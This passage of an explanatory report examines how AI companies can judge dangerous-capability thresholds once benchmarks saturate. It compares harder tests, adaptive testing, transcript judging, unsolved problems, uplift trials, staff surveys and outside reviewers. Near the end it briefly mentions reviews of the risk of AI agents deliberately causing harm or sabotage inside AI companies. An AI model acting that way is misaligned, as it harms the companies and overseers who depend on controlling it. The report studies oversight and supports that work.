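Finding flaws and causing harm are also different outcomes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. The NCSC's head credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Safeguards and quick repairs may be holding attackers back, attackers may be slower to adopt AI tools, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

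This matters for OpenAI's High level, which depends on whether a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. A surge in discoveries shows that finding flaws is becoming less of a bottleneck, but not that attackers can now turn those flaws into many more successful attacks. A company that waited for attack statistics to show this would find out only after the harm had begun.

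## Evidence that can replace a saturated score

When a company's tests have saturated, it has to judge a new model by other evidence. For a threshold decision, that evidence must distinguish models just below the threshold from models just above it. It must also be available before the company decides whether to release the model, and few substitutes meet both requirements.

### Harder tests

A harder test is the obvious replacement, but it is expensive to build. In early 2026, a METR researcher estimated in a personal post that measuring how long people take on 50 new tasks, each requiring 32 hours from a skilled person, would cost more than a million dollars, on top of the cost of designing the tasks. The estimate assumed that two people would complete each task, which would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work, not counting failed attempts. Only two years earlier, GPQA's cost of about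 a hundred thousand dollars had shocked many academics.

A million dollars is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, but it would buy little precision. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, doubling a model's horizon from 32 to 64 hours would raise its score by only 10 points, so the test would barely detect the change.

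Time is the more serious constraint. Tasks would have to become about ten times as long each year to keep up with the growth in time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured. After one year, 50 new tasks would need 32,000 hours of human work, and each attempt would occupy one person for eight weeks. After about 15 months, a single full-time attempt would take as long as the models' time horizon takes to double, and hiring more people wouldn't shorten it. Evaluators can instead ask experts to estimate how long the tasks would take, but the estimates are less accurate, and Cotra notes that METR already relies on them more often for its longest tasks.

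The METR researcher warned in the post that models may saturate new benchmarks before the benchmarks are finished. The researcher also forecast that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model.

Events since then mostly support the forecast. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did. Models still score very low on some tests, such as the unsolved Erdős problems, but a low score rules out a danger only if a dangerous model would score higher. A model could help someone build a weapon without solving any Erdős problem, so the forecast could come true while many benchmarks remain unsolved.

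The forecast is less convincing for the highest thresholds. In November, no model completed any of Epoch AI's work tasks to its standard for an employee. If models still failed those tasks in mid-2027, that would be good evidence that none was the superhuman research agent described in OpenAI's Critical level.

Readers of the post suggested cheaper tests. One proposed trying models on real tasks that someone already needs done, which would avoid paying people to do invented work. Others suggested video games and simulated businesses, where a model can always do better. Epoch AI also thinks harder tests could come from very long software projects and from strategy games such as Magic: The Gathering, where a model would have to improve over a series of games. Head-to-head games have no maximum score, because a stronger player keeps beating a weaker one. But nobody knows what level of play would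 correspond to a capability threshold.

A company with a threshold needs the answer to one particular question, and learning more about a model's other abilities may not help. One Epoch AI researcher, discussing whether benchmarks are doomed, made a fair point about benchmarks in general. The researcher described the present as almost a golden age of benchmarking, because models can do more than before and tests can therefore reveal more, even if they answer a shrinking share of the questions people have.

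AI has not yet made tests easy to design. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Adaptive testing

An evaluator who already has hard items can use them more efficiently in an adaptive test, a format that exam designers have used for decades. Hofmann and colleagues call their version for language models Fluid Benchmarking. They first fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Testing a new model then takes four steps:

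1. Give the model a first item, which is the same for every model.
2. Estimate its ability, θ, from all its answers so far.
3. Choose the unused item that carries the most information at that ability, a²P(1 - P).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the item budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

In an adaptive test, a correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. The score is an estimate of ability instead of the percentage of correct answers.

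Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on six models, using 61 to 94 versions of each, saved at different points in training. The table compares it with the common practice of picking items at random and reporting the percentage correct.

| Measure | Random, 10 items | Fluid, 10 items | Random, 500 items | Fluid, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 20.0 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
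| Fluctuation between successive versions (lower is better) | 29.0 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| Rank correlation between training progress and result (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The gains were largest when the budget was small. The adaptive method also selected fewer mislabelled items. On MMLU, a random sample of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while an adaptive sample contained 0.01.

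Fluid Benchmarking also detected progress that ordinary scores did not show. During the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage correct on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, did not rise consistently, but its estimated ability kept improving. The percentage weights every item equally, whereas the ability estimate gives more weight to items that separate strong models from weak ones.

This worked because HellaSwag still had items that were hard for that model. In the earlier test, which has 80 items of difficulty 0 and 20 of difficulty 4, the 20 hard items alone give a standard error of 0.45 for a model at ability 4, almost as good as the 0.39 from all 100. For a model at ability 8, the full test gives a standard error of about 1.6, and no subset can do better because a subset cannot carry more information than the whole test.

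Hofmann and colleagues add a statistical assumption that pulls extreme values towards ordinary ones, so a model that solved every item would still receive a finite ability estimate. The assumption would determine how far above the hardest items the estimate fell, and a company should therefore not treat the estimate as an upper limit on the model's ability.

Some methods of shortening a test could lower its ceiling. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) discards items on which nearly all models get the same result. One of its methods then ranks the remaining items by how much information they carry about a group of existing models. This is sensible for comparing similar models, but it removes the items that no model has solved, which a company may need to test its next model.

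Adaptive testing is most useful to a company that has suitable items but little time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, many of which gave little information about a given model. It could save more time on cyber ranges, where one attempt can take many hours. A company could also test a model repeatedly during training, as Hofmann and colleagues did, and learn before the release date whether the model was approaching a threshold.

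### Transcripts of solved tasks

Two models that solve the same tasks may solve them differently. A transcript records how a model reached its answer, including any visible reasoning and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) predicted models' ability from tasks they had solved, and shows how far a company could rely on such records.

The researchers used older results to simulate saturation, with about eight models from each half-year. They counted a task as saturated if the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved it. They based their predictions about the next half-year's models on correct solutions to up to 100 of these tasks in each field, and set aside the harder tasks to check the predictions.

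The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers compared four ways of using transcripts with a baseline that doesn't use them.

| Method | How it works | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Uses the average ability of the earlier models | 1.37 |
| Text features | Counts such things as length, hedging words and tool calls | 0.86 |
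| Embeddings | Converts each transcript into numbers that represent its content | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | An AI judge rates one transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | An AI judge compares two correct solutions and picks the more capable model | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had a squared error about 5.3 times lower than the baseline's, and it was the only method that did significantly better in the main statistical test. Its typical error was about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline, a factor of 2.3.

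To turn the judge's choices into an ability estimate, the researchers first had it compare earlier models of known ability. This showed how often the judge preferred the stronger model for a given gap in ability. If it prefers the stronger model 73% of the time when the gap is one unit, then a new model that wins 73% of its comparisons with a model of ability 1 probably has an ability of about 2.

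Pairwise judging is quick, and judging the models from one half-year cost between $55 and $105 in AI fees. It worked best in coding and cybersecurity, the only two fields where its advantage was statistically significant. An outside evaluator may get worse results than a model's developer, because many developers hide their models' reasoning. Without the reasoning, the error more than tripled in coding, cybersecurity and science. Still, in a separate coding test with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models tested.

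The simulated saturation was milder than real saturation because weaker models could still fail some of the "saturated" tasks. When the test included only tasks that every model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's, and in science it was no better than the baseline. The judgments could also be superficial. On one physics question, the judge preferred the stronger model's answer for its step-by-step derivation and missed a mistake in it.

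The method failed worst on models from early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared in the data. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judge underestimated every reasoning model, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. By the study's estimates, the best mathematics model of early 2025 was only about 1.5 units above the best of late 2024, so the judge's errors on the reasoning models were larger than that advance. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the squared error but left it far above the error for ordinary models.

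Pairwise judging failed when a new training method changed how models solve problems. Pairwise judging relies on a fixed relationship between a model's ability and the way it writes its solutions, and a new training method can break that relationship while sharply raising ability. In the main test, errors did not grow as new models moved further above the strongest earlier one.

A company most needs its tests to work when capabilities jump suddenly, because a model can go from well below a threshold to well above it between two assessments. The errors also made the new models look weaker than they were, which is the more dangerous direction. When the judge has no usable comparisons, the formula returns the average ability of the earlier models, and the company has probably already cleared those models. Collecting more transcripts may not help, because the judge can repeat the same mistake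 on each one.

A company knows when it has changed its training method, so it can at least avoid relying on transcripts after a change. At other times, an unexpectedly high estimate is a good reason to investigate a model, but a low estimate is not enough to clear it.

### Unsolved problems

Unsolved problems, like unknown flaws in real software, have no published answer for a model to memorise, and solving one shows a clear ability. First Proof and FrontierMath's set of open problems apply this idea to mathematics.

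Each problem, like those flaws, can be used only once, so one reader of the METR researcher's post suggested giving several models the same fresh batch at the same time.

An unsolved problem may have defeated many experts or merely attracted little interest, so its difficulty is hard to know in advance. Models can also solve too few problems to be compared reliably. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems and the other models solved none, but if two equally capable models solve two problems between them, one of them will solve both about half the time. Failure on such problems is therefore weak evidence that a model is below a threshold.

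Success is much more informative, but mainly about that field. Another reader compared theorem proving to chess and Go, where a program can search a fairly simple set of possible moves. That reader expected AI to surpass people at proving theorems well before it could do everything else people do. Checking solutions can also cause delays. First Proof needed thirty expert reviewers for ten problems, and in biology someone may have to test an idea in a laboratory.

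### Uplift trials

Many thresholds concern how much a model helps people, and an uplift trial measures this directly by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Its main drawback is that it is slow. The results of the trial with 153 novices appeared about six months after it ended.

A trial takes long enough that newer models will have overtaken the one it tested, so its results are likely to understate the danger. A company can save time by starting the trial before training ends, but then it tests an unfinished and probably weaker version, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4. Small groups also make the results less certain.

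Trials also become harder to run as AI becomes part of ordinary work. People willing to join a control group that works without AI may not be typical. By early 2026, METR's earlier method of measuring programmers' productivity had become less reliable, and METR was considering surveys and records of ordinary work as alternatives.

An uplift trial is therefore better suited to checking past decisions and other tests than to deciding whether to release a model. If a trial shows that people using a certain model succeed at a dangerous task, the company can run its quicker tests on that model and see what scores correspond to real help.

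### Surveys of staff and experts

A company can survey its staff within days, and people can take into account things that no test measures. Anthropic relied on this speed when it surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6. If no respondent thinks a model has crossed a threshold, a company needs about 60 answers to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in twenty similar people would disagree. But even a large survey can be wrong if the respondents misjudge the model in the same way.

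Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR suspected was because they had in mind its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

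Averages can mislead even when individual answers are accurate. Suppose that AI makes half of a researcher's work seven times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The average speed-up across the two halves is fourfold, but the researcher finishes the whole job only 1.75 times as fast. A single high answer also has a large effect on the mean of a small survey. The mean productivity gain in Anthropic's survey was 152%, but it would have been about 115% without the highest answer, 700%.

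Exaggerated productivity would make a model look more dangerous than it is, but the framing and coarse answer options that METR criticised in Anthropic's survey make it look less dangerous. Outside experts have less of a stake in the answer than staff, but they may know too little about an unreleased model. Companies could check respondents' judgement by also asking them to predict results that will soon be known, such as which tasks a model will complete. If respondents predict these badly, their answers about the threshold deserve less weight.

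### Outside reviewers with internal access

A reviewer with access to a company's internal data can examine all of these kinds of evidence, including unpublished results. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. An outsider without access could hardly have judged whether this evidence supported the company's conclusion.

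Companies attach conditions to such access. For its November assessment, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR about what is in them.

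METR had similar access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside an AI company. It could also read the models' reasoning. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control. A reviewer working with four companies at once can also make comparisons that no single company can.

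Reviewers still depend on what a company shows them. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic sabotage report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. Even with access, reviewers' estimates can still be imprecise, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress had a wide range.

These reviews are also slow. On 5 November, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed their early-warning threshold. The gap was sixteen weeks, about as long as time horizons now take to double. The finding was useful for decisions about later models but came too late for the models it concerned. A reviewer with permanent access could respond faster, because it would already know the company's data and would need to examine only what had changed.

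The table compares the substitutes for a company that has to decide about a new model within a few weeks.

| Evidence | Precision near the threshold | Typical bias | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tests | Good with enough items of the right difficulty | Weak elicitation understates ability | Months to build, days to run |
| Adaptive testing | Good only if hard items already exist | Difficulty estimates depend on older models | Hours to days |
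| Transcripts of solved tasks | Fair for ordinary gains, poor after a change in training method | Underestimates new kinds of model | Days |
| Unsolved problems | Poor, because their difficulty is unknown | Failure can hide substantial ability | Days to run, sometimes weeks to check |
| Uplift trials | Poor with small groups | Results describe an older, weaker model | Months |
| Surveys | Poor | People overrate their own gains; wording can hide risk | Days to weeks |
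| Outside reviewers | Limited by the company's own evidence | Reviewers see what the company shows them | Weeks to months |
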